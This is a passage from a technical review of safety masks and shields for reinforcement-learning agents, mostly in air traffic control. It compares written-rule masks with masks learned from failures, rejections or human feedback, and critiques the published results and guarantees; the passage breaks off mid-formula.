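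The mask enforces the aircraft's performance limits and fixed procedures. The simulation has three flight levels, and at the top level the mask removes the nine actions that include a climb. Li and colleagues let the mask permit actions that bring aircraft too close together because they reason that an agent with more room to explore learns a more robust policy. They discourage these actions by penalising them and ending the episode.

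Their policy network starts from random logits and refines them in ten steps, a technique called diffusion. This lets it give high probabilities to several different manoeuvres at once, such as a left turn and a climb, so the agent still has a good option if the mask forbids one. In the densest traffic, the agent succeeded in 94.1 percent of runs and had about 59 percent fewer near mid-air collisions than the next best method.

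Li and colleagues' mask does nothing to keep two aircraft apart, although they call the actions it permits safe. Keeping aircraft apart is the hardest part of the task, and leaving it out makes the mask easy to get right. About one run in 17 still failed in the densest traffic.

### MAF-Net and the storm task

In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with MAF-Net for Safe Trajectory Planning*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) include aircraft separation in the written rules. They consider regions with limited air traffic control, where aircraft have to find their own way around storms.

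The main simulation covers 200 by 200 nautical miles. All aircraft fly at the same altitude at 400 knots and enter at random times. Each has to reach an exit point while staying at least 5 miles from other aircraft and avoiding storms. The storms have radii of 10 to 25 miles and move at 50 to 90 knots. Every 12 seconds, each aircraft chooses a heading change of up to 30 degrees in either direction. A run lasts at most 30 minutes.

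Each aircraft has its own policy network, and during training a central network estimates the value of all their actions together. An aircraft earns 10 points for reaching the exit and is penalized 10 for losing separation and 8 for flying too close to a storm. Smaller penalties discourage detours and turns. Pang and colleagues also use a cost limit of the kind described earlier, but it can't guarantee that a particular action is safe. They therefore add a filter, the Multi-head Action Filter Network (MAF-Net), between the policy and the aircraft.

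At each step, a program divides the compass into 12 bins of 30 degrees, which line up with 12 sensor probes that reach 30 nautical miles. It gives each bin a label:

- 0 if the heading would lead to a loss of separation from an aircraft or a storm (unsafe)
- 1 if the heading is safe and within 30 degrees of the direction to the exit (desired)
- 0.5 if the heading is safe but points elsewhere (undesired)

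MAF-Net receives the proposed action, the aircraft's state and these labels. It has three output branches, or heads. Head 1 projects an unsafe heading onto the nearest safe one. Head 2 leaves a desired heading unchanged. Head 3 penalises an undesired heading by the square of its distance from a desired one. Pang and colleagues trained MAF-Net on random actions, then kept it fixed while the aircraft learned.

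### Results with and without the filter

They compared the full system with three alternatives. Fast Marching Tree is a planner that searches for collision-free paths. DDPG is an established learning algorithm for continuous actions, and IDDPG is their multi-agent version of DDPG, used here without the filter. Each cell gives three percentages over 100 runs: losses of separation from aircraft, losses of separation from storms, and exits reached.

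| Method | 4 aircraft | 6 aircraft | 8 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Marching Tree | 6 / 1 / 93 | 12 / 1 / 87 | 17 / 1 / 82 |
| DDPG | 0 / 3 / 97 | 2 / 8 / 90 | 1 / 15 / 84 |
| IDDPG | 0 / 1 / 99 | 0 / 2 / 98 | 0 / 5 / 95 |
| IDDPG with MAF-Net | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 1 / 99 | 0 / 1 / 99 |

Most of the improvement over the planner came from IDDPG, which had no losses of separation between aircraft even without the filter. With eight aircraft, MAF-Net reduced storm violations from 5 percent to 1 percent. If these are percentages of runs, a gap this large would appear about one time in five even if the filter made no difference.

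The filter also helped during training. With it, the total rate of separation losses fell below 1 percent after 3,000 episodes and stayed there until training ended at 20,000. Without it, the rate reached a similar level after 4,000 episodes but sometimes rose above 1 percent again after 14,000.

Pang and colleagues then tested larger areas, with up to 45 aircraft in 600 by 600 nautical miles, where 99 percent reached their exits. They describe this as doubling the capacity of current operations. But the traffic was thinner than in the original test with eight aircraft, at one aircraft per 8,000 square nautical miles instead of one per 5,000. The larger tests therefore show that the method can run with many aircraft, but not that it can handle more crowded airspace.

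The results for these larger areas also omit separation losses. In the table above, the three percentages always add up to 100, so every failure was a loss of separation. If the same is true in the larger areas, a 99 percent success rate means a 1 percent rate of separation losses.

### Position noise and conflicting figures

Another test added random errors to the aircraft's movement. An aircraft normally covers 1.33 nautical miles in each 12-second step. The simulation multiplied this distance by $1 + u$, where $u$ is a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The table gives results for the full system at some of the values of $\sigma$ tested.

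| Noise level $\sigma$ | Loss of separation, aircraft | Loss of separation, storms | Exits reached | Distance flown / straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.0% | 99.0% | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 3.0% | 95.5% | 1.40 |
| 0.8 | 3.0% | 4.5% | 92.5% | 1.59 |
| 1.0 | 7.5% | 17.5% | 75.0% | 1.64 |

The noise that causes the fall from 99 to 75 percent is severe. When $\sigma$ is 1, an aircraft moves backwards in about one step in six. When $\sigma$ is 0.5, the error in each step has a standard deviation of about 0.67 miles, and the system still does fairly well. However, the test is lenient in one respect, because the noise only changes how far an aircraft moves along its heading. A crosswind would push it sideways, towards headings that the filter may have marked unsafe. Pang and colleagues also assume that the aircraft observe the storms' tracks perfectly.

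Some of the published figures disagree. The rate of separation losses between aircraft is zero in the comparison with other methods but 1.0 percent in the noise test with the noise set to zero. Routes in the noise test are 33 percent longer than a straight line, but those of the full system are 8 percent longer in a separate test of its parts. The difference in separation losses could be due to chance, but the gap in route length is harder to explain unless the tests used different scenarios. For five aircraft in the original area, the success rate is 99 percent in the results table but 100 percent in the text.

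### What a 30-degree bin can distinguish

The filter's labels are coarse compared with the separation minimum. At the probes' full range of 30 nautical miles, a bin is $30 \times \pi/6 \approx 15.7$ nautical miles wide, about three times the 5-mile minimum. Bins narrow to 5 miles only at a range of about 9.5 miles.

Pang and colleagues don't specify how the program checks a bin, but a simple check could be too lax or too strict. If it tests only a line down the middle, the program could miss an aircraft near the edge of the bin, which at full range is almost 8 miles from that line. If it tests the whole bin, the program would mark the entire bin unsafe because of one aircraft near an edge, including headings that would pass more than 10 miles from that aircraft. A more elaborate check could project where each aircraft will be, but one label would still have to cover 30 degrees of headings.

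There is also little time to correct a mistake. Two aircraft flying towards each other at 400 knots each have a closing speed of 800 knots. If they start 30 miles apart, they use up the 25-mile margin in about 112 seconds, or nine steps.

If one of them turns by an angle $\theta$ and the other keeps its course, their closest distance is

$$d_{\min} = d \sin(\theta/2),$$

where $d$ is their distance at the moment of the turn. This ignores the time the turn takes. At 30 miles, a turn of about 19 degrees is enough to keep them 5 miles apart. A minute later, they are 16.7 miles apart and the necessary turn is 35 degrees, more than an aircraft can make in one step.

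The formula also assumes that only one aircraft turns. Two aircraft flying towards each other, one east and one west, still meet if both turn 30 degrees towards the north. The aircraft in this system share their positions, headings, speeds and routes every second, but each chooses its next turn separately. A label based on the other aircraft keeping its course can therefore permit a turn that leads to a collision. Separate shields avoid this problem by being stricter than a joint shield.

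A false prohibition can also leave an aircraft without a safe choice. Because a turn can't exceed 30 degrees per step, an aircraft can reach at most three bins, and a storm with a radius of 25 miles could block all of them. The published algorithm has no fallback action for this case.

### Written rules inside a trained network

MAF-Net is a trained network, but people wrote the criterion it applies. The 5-mile minimum and the 30-degree range around the exit direction are explicit rules. Unlike the feasibility classifier described earlier, MAF-Net still needs the labels as input when the system is in use.

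Pang and colleagues use a network so that the filter doesn't interrupt learning. Exact projection can replace different forbidden turns with the same permitted one, so a small change in the policy's choice may not change what the aircraft does. The gradient is then zero and gives no direction for adjusting the policy. A network that approximates the projection smoothly can pass on a nonzero gradient. The ray mask described earlier avoids this problem without training, but it requires the permitted region to be in one piece. The safe headings around a storm may lie on both sides of it, so a trained filter could have an advantage there.

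However, the network only approximates the labels, so it might choose a heading from a bin marked unsafe even when a safe one is within reach. A program that applied the labels directly would never do this. Pang and colleagues don't report how often the network makes this mistake.

They also didn't compare MAF-Net with the rules alone, for example by replacing each unsafe heading with the nearest heading in a safe bin. Without this baseline, we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from the network and how much from the labels it receives.

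In a test of the individual heads, an agent with only Head 1 learned in about 1,000 episodes, while agents with only Head 2 or only Head 3 took about 4,000. Much of the faster learning therefore seems to come from moving unsafe headings to safe ones, which a written rule could also do. With Head 3 alone, 8 percent of runs came closer to a storm than allowed. The full version was the most stable and had the best balance of safety and efficiency.

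The training algorithm also weakens the filter by adding random exploration noise to the heading after MAF-Net has approved it. The noise starts with a standard deviation of 1 and shrinks to 0.03. If 1 represents the largest permitted turn, the initial standard deviation is 30 degrees, the width of a bin. If the noise uses the same scale as the labels, on which headings run from −1 to 1, it is 180 degrees. Either way, the initial noise can easily push an approved heading into an unsafe bin.

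Pang and colleagues write that only safe and efficient actions guide learning, but their algorithm adds noise to the heading after the filter and stores the result, which might no longer pass the filter. Adding the noise before the filter would fix this.

The paper acknowledges that its system relies on a rule-based mask. It suggests for future work that more adaptive masking, using human feedback or large language models, might help the system cope with new situations, but it tests neither option.

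The proposal makes more sense for some labels than for others. Whether two projected paths come within 5 miles of each other is a geometry calculation, which a person or a language model is unlikely to do better than a program. The rule that separates desired from undesired headings is cruder. An aircraft flying around a large storm may need to point well away from its exit for several minutes, and the rule marks those headings as undesired even when they are the best available. People could label such cases better, or say when 5 miles is too little, although controllers may disagree with one another.

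### Fewer actions without a mask

Giving an agent fewer actions to choose from is another way to keep it from making poor choices. The agents that Carvell and colleagues trained for two aircraft had only five actions. They could still produce the larger turns that controllers use, because a technique called online action-stacking combines several small instructions into one.

During training, the agent loses 1 point after an instruction, then 0.9 at the next step, then 0.8, and so on until the penalty reaches zero after ten steps. A new instruction restarts the sequence. Before weighting, the total penalty is 5.5 points for one instruction, 11 for two instructions ten steps apart, and only 6.5 for two in a row, so the agent learns to issue its instructions in bursts.

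When the agent is in use, the program freezes the aircraft's positions and queries the policy for an action. If the policy selects a right turn of 10 degrees, the program updates the instructed heading and queries it again. This repeats until the policy selects no action or a different one. Seven right turns in a row become a single instruction to turn right by 70 degrees.

In a test where two aircraft only had to follow their routes, agents without the penalty issued an average of 113 instructions per 30-minute episode. The penalty cut this to 14.5, and stacking cut it to 7.2. An agent with 37 actions issued 6.3, but the difference was not statistically significant.

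Keeping the aircraft apart was much harder. As mentioned earlier, the agent with five actions had one loss of separation in 100 episodes, and the agent with 37 had nine. The agent with five actions issued 81.2 instructions per episode, and the agent with 37 issued 126.3. Even the lower figure is one instruction every 22 seconds for only two aircraft, and it exceeds the study's target of fewer than 30 per aircraft. Both agents trained for more than 30 million steps, though the one with 37 actions might do better with more training.

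A smaller set of actions makes learning easier, but the agent can still turn an aircraft into another's path, as its one loss of separation shows. A designer could add a safety mask, but it would have to check the combined instruction. In the earlier example, the mask permits turns of −30, −10 and +30 degrees but forbids 0 and +10. An agent that builds its turns in steps of 10 degrees has to pass through +10 to reach +30, so a mask that checked each step would block the permitted +30 turn.

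### Checking written plans by simulation

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) presents a third approach. Its agent, Agent Mallard, uses written strategies and no reinforcement learning, and simulates each plan before issuing any instructions.

Mallard simplifies the problem by assuming that aircraft follow fixed satellite-guided routes. Each route has an extra lane on each side, 3.5 nautical miles from its centreline, so the two extra lanes are 7 miles apart. The navigation standard keeps an aircraft within 1 mile of its lane, so an aircraft in one extra lane stays at least 7 − 1 − 1 = 5 miles from an aircraft in the other. The controller can also choose among a few lanes instead of 72 headings.

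The program begins with the most efficient plan for each aircraft and simulates the next hour. It also simulates variations in wind, slow responses from pilots and 15 minutes without radio contact to test whether the plan keeps the aircraft separated. If it finds conflicts, it classifies the earliest one by the two aircraft's relative headings, speeds and vertical movement.

Each class has a ranked list of strategies that draws on controllers' expertise. If two aircraft are flying toward each other at the same level, the preferred strategy is for both to move to the lane on their left or both to the lane on their right, which puts them in opposite lanes. Other strategies include sending one aircraft up or down a level, or having one follow the other at the same speed.

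Solving one conflict can create another, so Mallard simulates the whole sector again after each change. If conflicts remain, it deals with the next one, and if it gets stuck, it undoes the last change and tries another strategy. It accepts the first plan without conflicts. If it finds none, it falls back to sending the two aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerting a human controller.

This approach combines written rules with a check against a model. People choose which manoeuvres to consider, and the simulation tests whether a given one is safe in the present traffic. The simulation covers only a sample of possible outcomes, so unlike a shield built for the worst case, it can miss a rare combination of wind and pilot delay. The approach improves on a mask over single actions by evaluating a complete plan for every aircraft.

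The search stops after three changes, although Kent and colleagues note that the limit could be higher. With the published limit, a sector with four unrelated conflicts in the next hour would probably trigger the fallback, even if each conflict was easy to solve. A higher limit would take more computing time, and three rounds with five strategies for each conflict already require up to 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 simulations of the sector. Pepper and colleagues report simulating a single sector at 50 times real time. At that speed, each simulated hour takes 72 seconds, and the worst case would take about three hours. To finish sooner, Mallard would need a faster simulation, many processors or early success with its preferred strategies.

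The evidence for Mallard is still preliminary. Controllers who reviewed its reasoning in example scenarios found it broadly familiar, and in early tests on a few training exercises, Mallard resolved conflicts without creating new ones. Kent and colleagues don't yet report success rates, so nobody can compare Mallard's safety with that of the learned systems.

They also exclude severe weather that forces aircraft off the fixed routes. In that situation, control would return to people or to another tool.

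## The case for learning the mask from the agent's experience

The air traffic systems described above all depend on rules or strategies that people wrote in advance. An agent can also find out which actions to avoid by trying them. A game may reject an impossible command, a pointless move changes nothing, and a dangerous one may end in a crash. If a program can build a mask from these outcomes, nobody has to list the bad actions. In *No Prior Mask*, Zhong, Yang and Zhao (2024) argue that listing them by hand becomes very difficult when the state is complex and the right mask changes with it.

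The methods learn from different signals, and the choice of signal largely determines whether the mask removes useless actions or dangerous ones.

### Learning from rejected commands

In Zork, a text adventure, the player types commands such as "open the mailbox". If a command makes no sense, the game rejects it with a message, for example that there are no trees to climb. In *Learn What Not to Learn* (2018), Zahavy, Haroush and colleagues turned these replies into a signal that is 1 for a rejected command and 0 otherwise. They trained one network to predict rejections from the game's text and another to estimate the value of each command. The agent chooses the most valuable command that the rejection network hasn't ruled out.

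The rejection signal is kept separate from the reward because a rejection arrives immediately, while learning from reward alone can be extremely slow. With reward alone, the theoretical worst-case number of tries wasted on a command that does nothing contains the factor $(1-\gamma)^{-5}$, which is 10 billion when the discount $\gamma$ is 0.99.

The feasibility classifier that Zabounidis and colleagues trained uses a fixed cut-off. Action elimination, the method that Zahavy and colleagues developed, also considers how much evidence there is. It removes action $a$ in state $s$ only if

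$$\hat\theta_a^\top x(s) - \sqrt{\beta\, x(s)^\top V_a^{-1} x(s)} > \ell.$$

Here $x(s)$ is a list of state features from the last layer of the rejection network. The weights $\hat\theta_a$ come from a linear regression on past attempts at $a$, so the first term is the predicted rejection rate. The square root is a margin of error, whose size depends on the constant $\beta$. The matrix $V_a$ grows with each attempt at $a$, so the margin shrinks as the agent tries $a$ in similar states. The threshold $\ell$ is the highest rejection rate an acceptable action can have.

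Suppose the agent keeps trying "climb the tree" in one room without trees, and nothing it learns elsewhere applies there. Zahavy and colleagues used $\beta = 0.5$ and a threshold of $\ell = 0.6$. If $V_a$ starts at 1, the predicted rejection rate after $n$ rejections is $n/(n+1)$ and the margin is $\sqrt{0.5/(n+1)}$. After three rejections, the prediction is 0.75 and the margin is 0.35. The difference of 0.40 is below the threshold, so the command stays available. After seven, the prediction is 0.875 and the margin is 0.25. The difference of 0.625 exceeds the threshold, so the mask removes the command.

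Zahavy and colleagues prove that, with a suitable $\beta$, this rule is very likely never to remove a valid action. It also limits the number of times the agent tries an invalid one to $4\beta/(u-\ell)^2 + 1$, where $u$ is the lowest rejection rate of any invalid action. With the values above and $u = 1$, the limit is 13 tries. The proof assumes that the rejection rate is a linear function of fixed features. In the experiments, the features changed as the network learned, and the researchers kept $\beta$ fixed instead of calculating it. The rule is still a sensible precaution in that setting, but the full guarantee doesn't apply.

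The learned mask helped most when there were many irrelevant commands. In one quest, the agent had 215 commands and needed only 15 of them. With the mask, it learned about as well as an agent given a hand-picked list of 35 commands, and much better than one without a mask.

In the full game, the agent scored 39 out of a possible 350 points after a million steps with a list of 131 commands. Earlier programs had scored 13.5 with about 150 commands and 8.8 with about 500. But the list of 131 came from a tutorial for solving the game, so people had already done much of the filtering. With 1,227 commands, the agent scored 16, and another million steps didn't improve its score. These scores are generous because they average the best result from each of five runs.

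Zabounidis and colleagues object that elimination methods don't measure how much harm mask errors do. The proof for Zork puts a limit on how often the mask removes a valid command, but not on how many points the agent would lose as a result.

*I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that* (2019) describes an alternative in which the signal changes the agent's value estimates, not the list of actions. This might make the agent less dependent on a mask, since its estimates would reflect the rejections.

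Reboul and colleagues point out that even when one attempt is enough to show whether an action is allowed, the agent must first reach the states where it can make that attempt. For example, a player who never finds the cellar doesn't learn which commands work there.

Rejection signals are well suited to learning masks that block illegal actions. They are less useful for safety, because many environments carry out dangerous actions instead of rejecting them. The air traffic simulator that Carvell and colleagues used is one example.

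### Removing duplicate actions

No Prior Mask needs neither a rejection signal nor a reward. Zhong and colleagues compare what actions do. They measure how different two actions are in state $s$ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of the next state $s'$:

$$M(s, a_i, a_j) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P(s' \mid s, a_i)\,\|\,P(s' \mid s, a_j)\bigr).$$

If every pair of actions in a group differs by less than a threshold $\epsilon$, the mask keeps one arbitrary action from the group and removes the rest.

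Computing these distributions directly is impractical when each state is an image, so Zhong and colleagues train a network to predict which action the agent took from the states before and after a step. The network can't distinguish between actions that have the same effect. For example, suppose an agent chooses at random among "left", "right" and a copy of "right". After a move to the right, the network gives each version of "right" a probability of 1/2, up from 1/3 before the move. Both probabilities rise by the same factor, so the difference between the two actions is zero. The probability of "left" falls to zero, which makes its difference from "right" infinite.

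This method can recover much of a legality mask without labels. In MiniGrid, "pick up" has the same effect as doing nothing when no object is in front of the agent, so the mask can remove it. In the Atari game Demon Attack, when the player had no bullets and could only move sideways, the 18 actions fell into three groups: left, right and stay.

Zhong and colleagues also tested a four-room world in which the action list contained up to 32 copies of the action "right". As they added copies, an ordinary agent learned more slowly or failed, while the masked agent still learned quickly. Because the mask doesn't depend on the reward, they could train it once in a maze and reuse it for other goals in the same maze.

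They prove that merging similar actions changes the value of a policy by at most

$$\frac{\gamma\, r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{2\epsilon},$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step. This bound is too loose to be useful at the settings they recommend. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, it allows a loss of about $3{,}130\, r_{\max}$, although no policy can be worth more than $100\, r_{\max}$. To say anything, the bound would need an $\epsilon$ below about 0.00005. It also assumes that the network has estimated the differences correctly. The evidence for the method is therefore mainly experimental.

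*Learning State-Specific Action Masks for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also bases its masks on behavioural similarity, using the idea of bisimulation. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) defines two states as bisimilar if every action brings the same immediate reward in both and leads to equivalent next states with the same probabilities. Including the reward matters when two actions lead to the same next state but earn different rewards. Zhong and colleagues assume that the reward depends only on the state, so their mask could treat two such actions as duplicates.

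Removing duplicate actions doesn't make an agent safe. The mask keeps a turn that causes a collision because its effect differs from those of the other turns. The mask can also keep the more dangerous of two similar actions. Suppose two actions are identical except that one has a 0.1 percent chance of a crash and the other has a 1 percent chance. The divergence between them is about 0.007 in one direction and 0.014 in the other. Both figures are below 0.05, so the program may merge the two actions and keep the one with the 1 percent chance of a crash.

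### Recording catastrophes

Learning a mask requires a signal that marks dangerous actions. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) uses catastrophes as that signal. Each time an agent takes a catastrophic action, the program stores the state and the action in a table, and the mask forbids that action in that state from then on. If the table forbids every action in a state, a default policy takes over.

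A table that records which actions are unsafe in each state keeps an agent from repeating a recorded mistake. A neural network can't guarantee this, because it may forget. *I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that* notes that deep learning agents tend to return periodically to dangerous states after a new policy makes them forget those states exist. The table also never blocks a safe action if its labels are correct, and agents can share it.

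Shperberg and colleagues tested this in a grid where about 94 percent of episodes contained no lava and the rest had one of about $2 \times 10^{25}$ possible lava arrangements. The penalty for stepping into lava was 1,000 points, and the reward for reaching the goal was 10. The agents couldn't see the lava, but they received a code identifying its arrangement. Only the agent with the table reliably learned the best route. Several others, including an ordinary agent in most runs, learned to stay almost still, probably because they kept repeating such heavily penalized mistakes. Ten agents sharing one table found the best route about ten times faster than ten agents with separate tables.

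This works because a few arrangements account for most of the lava the agents meet. The table doesn't generalise, so a rare arrangement is as dangerous to an experienced agent as to a new one. The table would be almost useless in a continuous environment, because two aircraft practically never return to exactly the same positions and speeds. Shperberg and colleagues suggest combining the table with a network that generalises, but this would bring back the risk of blocking safe actions.

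They also make the strong assumption that the agent learns immediately which action was the mistake. In the earlier cliff example, a car that brakes one step too late goes over the edge two steps after the mistake. A table that recorded the last action as the mistake would forbid braking at the edge and still allow the earlier action that caused the fall.

### Learning a model from failures

A program can trace an undesired event back to the actions that led to it if it has a model of what leads to what. In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) describe a program that learns this model while the agent trains. The program records sequences of actions and responses, including undesired events such as hitting a wall, and arranges them in a tree. It then merges points in the tree whose continuations agree, which produces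 a small state machine. It uses the state machine to compute a shield by the backward method of Alshiekh and colleagues, and rebuilds the shield regularly as more data comes in.

Merging histories lets the mask forbid actions the agent has never tried. Suppose a robot reaches a corner by two routes, and the same moves have the same results after both, so the program merges the two histories. If moving north after one route hit a wall, the mask also forbids moving north after the other.

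Early in training, the program has little data that could contradict a merge, so it may combine situations that are different. Waga and colleagues therefore merge two points only if they share a long enough continuation. They also treat untried actions as safe, because otherwise the shield would forbid almost everything at the start and the agent could not explore.

The method led to fewer episodes with undesired events than ordinary training in all seven tasks tested, with 30 runs of each. The number fell by about 77 percent in a car racing game, but by only 20 percent, from 6,996 to 5,623, in a grid where a robot had to avoid the walls and another robot.

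The effect on the trained agents was mixed. The share of test episodes without undesired events rose from 57 to 100 percent in a taxi game but fell from 80 to 73 percent in the grid with two robots. Waga and colleagues think that the shield in the grid generalised too far from some of the agent's early failures and blocked exploration that the agent needed.

Waga and colleagues prove that the shield is safe once the learned model covers everything the real system can do. They expect that coverage only in the limit, after the agent has explored every available action, and the proof puts no limit on the number of failures before then. The method also needs human input. For the racing game, Waga and colleagues defined the undesired event and reduced each image to a few facts, such as whether the car was on the road and which way the road curved.

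### Starting with a partial list

*Safety Through Permissibility* (Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu, 2024) requires more human input. It defines an action as non-permissible if it can't lead to the best possible result, and includes unsafe actions by assuming that they end the episode with the lowest possible reward. A person lists some of the non-permissible actions, and the program replaces any of these that the agent chooses.

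In their driving task, the list forbids steering further towards an edge of the road once the car is more than halfway from the centre to that edge. If the agent tries this, the program reverses the steering. The agent learned to stay on the road in 40 episodes, while an ordinary agent struggled to learn the task at all. The gain was smaller in a game where a bird flies through gaps between pipes. Training took 1,550 episodes instead of 1,750.

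The permissibility shield is a hand-written mask in this report's terms, although its designers emphasise learning. Experience changes the agent's value estimates, which may also steer the agent away from bad actions that aren't on the shield's list, but it doesn't add anything to the list. Politowicz and colleagues leave building the list automatically to future work.

The paper claims that the shield guarantees correct behaviour but acknowledges that it protects the agent for only one step. A car may pass the halfway mark going too fast for any steering to keep it on the road. An accident can therefore happen even if the shield blocks every listed action, and the paper doesn't report how many accidents happened during training.

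### Known rules and unreadable states

Sometimes people know the rules exactly, but a program can't determine from its raw input whether they apply. In Sudoku, a player may not repeat a number in a row or column. This rule is easy to write as a mask if the program is given the numbers on the board, and much harder if it is given only a picture of handwritten digits. *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Dastani and Wang, 2026) combines written rules with a network that learns to read the state.

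People supply three things:

- a list of propositions that may be true or false, such as "cell (1,2) contains a 1"
- constraints on which propositions can be true together, for example that a cell can't contain two numbers
- a precondition for each action, such as that writing a 1 in cell (1,1) requires that no other cell in that row or column contains a 1

The program compiles the constraints into a logical circuit that gives zero probability to impossible boards. A neural network looks at the image and sets the probabilities of the possible ones. Nobody labels the digits. The only feedback is whether a move broke a constraint. The estimated probability that action $a$ is allowed is

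$$\hat P(a \mid s) = \sum_{m\,\models\,\varphi_a} \Pr(m \mid s),$$

where the sum runs over all boards $m$ that satisfy the precondition $\varphi_a$. Training moves this estimate towards 1 after a move that breaks no constraint and towards 0 after one that does.

Suppose the network gives a 30 percent chance that the digit in cell (1,2) is a 1 and a 70 percent chance that it is a 4, and there are no other digits nearby. The estimated probability that the agent is allowed to write a 1 in cell (1,1) is then 70 percent. If the agent writes the 1 and breaks the rule, training shifts the network towards classifying the digit in cell (1,2) as a 1. The program builds the mask by checking every precondition against the most likely board. If the correction makes 1 the most likely digit in that cell, the mask may also forbid several other moves that conflict with it.

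Han and colleagues tested this generalisation by training on a single bad move. Their method made four actions less likely, while a standard method that penalises violations made only that move less likely.

The table gives the percentage of training episodes with at least one violation. PLPG, an earlier method, learns a softer mask that makes risky actions less likely without removing them.

| Task | No mask | PLPG | Neuro-symbolic mask |
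|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, 5×5 | 100 | 18.3 | 4.3 |
| Ten queens on a chessboard | 100 | 98.2 | 1.5 |
| Colouring a graph (first of four) | 98.6 | 5.9 | 0.7 |
| Sudoku from images, 2×2 | 60.0 | 16.1 | 6.1 |
| Sudoku from images, 5×5 | 100 | 53.7 | 2.5 |

The masked agent also earned or tied for the highest reward in all 16 versions of the tasks. When Han and colleagues replaced the circuit with an ordinary neural network, performance became unstable, so the written constraints seem to matter as much as the learning.

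Most violations came early, before the network could read the boards. Choosing the single most likely board also ignores how uncertain the reading is. The mask treats a digit that is 51 percent likely to be a 4 the same as one that is 99 percent likely to be a 4, whereas action elimination would require more evidence before removing an action. If a wrong reading could cause an accident, the mask should also forbid actions that are unsafe on other plausible readings.

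These masks block illegal moves, but legal moves can still lead to dead ends. A queen can be safe from every other queen on the board and still leave no safe square for the next one, so the agent has to learn to plan ahead. The method also needs correct rules, and the circuit can grow exponentially with the number of propositions and constraints. The 5×5 image puzzle already has 125 propositions and 782 clauses.

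### Whether the agent has to do harm first

The main objection to learning a safety mask from experience is that the agent apparently has to take unsafe actions to learn which ones are unsafe. How serious this is depends on how much harm the agent does before the mask works. The studies measure this harm differently, and none reports how many violations occurred before its mask became reliable.

| Method | What people supply | Cost of learning |
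|---|---|---|
| Action elimination | A rejection signal | Up to 13 tries per invalid action and state in the example above |
| No Prior Mask | No labels or rules | 50,000 to 1,000,000 steps of exploration, violations not counted |
| Table of catastrophes | A label for each catastrophic action | One catastrophe per state and action |
| Dynamic shielding | Undesired events and simplified observations | 5,623 episodes with undesired events in the grid with two robots |
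| Permissibility shield | A partial list of forbidden actions | Violations not counted |
| Neuro-symbolic mask | Propositions, constraints and preconditions | Violations in 0.1 to 6.1 percent of training episodes |

Thirteen rejected commands in Zork use up only thirteen turns, but even one loss of separation between aircraft would be unacceptable. The lowest violation rate in the table, 0.1 percent, still means one violation in every thousand training episodes.

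The usual reply is to let the agent fail in a simulator. Shperberg and colleagues add that a simulator can identify the real mistake, by running backwards from the accident to the last moment when it was avoidable. Using a simulator removes the harm but makes the mask depend on the simulator's accuracy. In the London simulation described earlier, the average error in a Boeing 737-800's descent rate puts its altitude off by more than the vertical separation minimum within two minutes. A mask learned from this simulator without a safety margin could permit a descent through another aircraft's level.

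A simulator accurate enough to train the mask might also be accurate enough to compute a shield, which needs no trial and error. Learning has the advantage when the simulator is too complex for a program to check every state, as it would be with dozens of aircraft. But then the agent also sees only a sample of the possible dangers.

Learning the mask from existing records also avoids new accidents. Shperberg and colleagues point out that experts already trace the causes of aviation accidents and self-driving car crashes, so these experts could supply the labels. But accidents are rare, and ordinary traffic records mostly show controllers doing the right thing. They show which turn a controller chose but give little evidence of what would have happened after the other turns.

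The mask's effect then depends on how it treats missing data. Under the rule from Zork, the mask permits an action with no recorded attempts, because the action's predicted rejection rate is zero and its margin of error is the widest. Dynamic shielding also permits untried actions, so either method would forbid nothing if it learned only from safe traffic. A mask that instead forbade every action missing from the records would block many acceptable turns and could leave an aircraft in an unusual situation with no permitted action.

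The remaining reply is that a good method generalises from its failures, so it needs only a few. The neuro-symbolic mask is the best evidence for this, but it could infer four bad moves from one because people had given it the rules of the game. Dynamic shielding, which had less help from people, still went through thousands of bad episodes in the two-robot grid, and its generalisations made the trained agent less safe.

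Its result in the racing game suggests a better way to use experience, which is to learn from warning signs that come before the harm. The harmful event was a spin, in which the car left the road and kept rotating. Waga and colleagues had the shield learn from the car staying off the road for several steps in a row, and spins during training fell by about 77 percent. An air traffic mask could similarly learn from aircraft that come within 8 miles of each other, before they reach the 5-mile minimum. People would still have to choose the warning sign, and some dangerous situations develop without one. Even then, a controller can provide a label by vetoing an instruction before the aircraft receives it, so no one has to wait for a near miss.

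## The case for learning the mask from people

The main attraction of learning a mask from people is that experts can often recognise a bad action even if they can't write a rule that covers every such action. An air traffic controller, for example, can veto an instruction without writing down the rule it breaks. When instructors assessed the air traffic agent Hawk, they found safety problems that the experts' rules hadn't prevented.

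Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, argue that hand-coded rules don't scale to complex environments where accidents take many forms. They therefore left "catastrophe" undefined and let the person watching the agent decide what to block. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, add that some requirements are partly subjective, such as avoiding uncomfortable manoeuvres when driving.

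### Four kinds of feedback

| Feedback | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Veto of a proposed action | This action is unacceptable in this state | Actions the agent never proposes |
| Safe or unsafe label | Which side of the line the behaviour falls on | Which step was at fault, if the label covers a sequence |
| Preference between two actions | Which of the two is better | Whether either one is acceptable |
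| Demonstration | One acceptable action in each state the expert visits | Every other action |

A veto gives the same yes-or-no information as a label, but it prevents the harm and requires someone to watch in real time. An action that wasn't vetoed can be counted as safe only if that person was paying attention.

Preferences are easy to give but cannot define a mask by themselves. Suppose a controller looks at one traffic situation and prefers a heading change of −30 degrees to −10, and −10 to flying straight on. The usual way to learn from such choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each action a cost $C$ and predicts that the person will prefer $a$ to $b$ with probability

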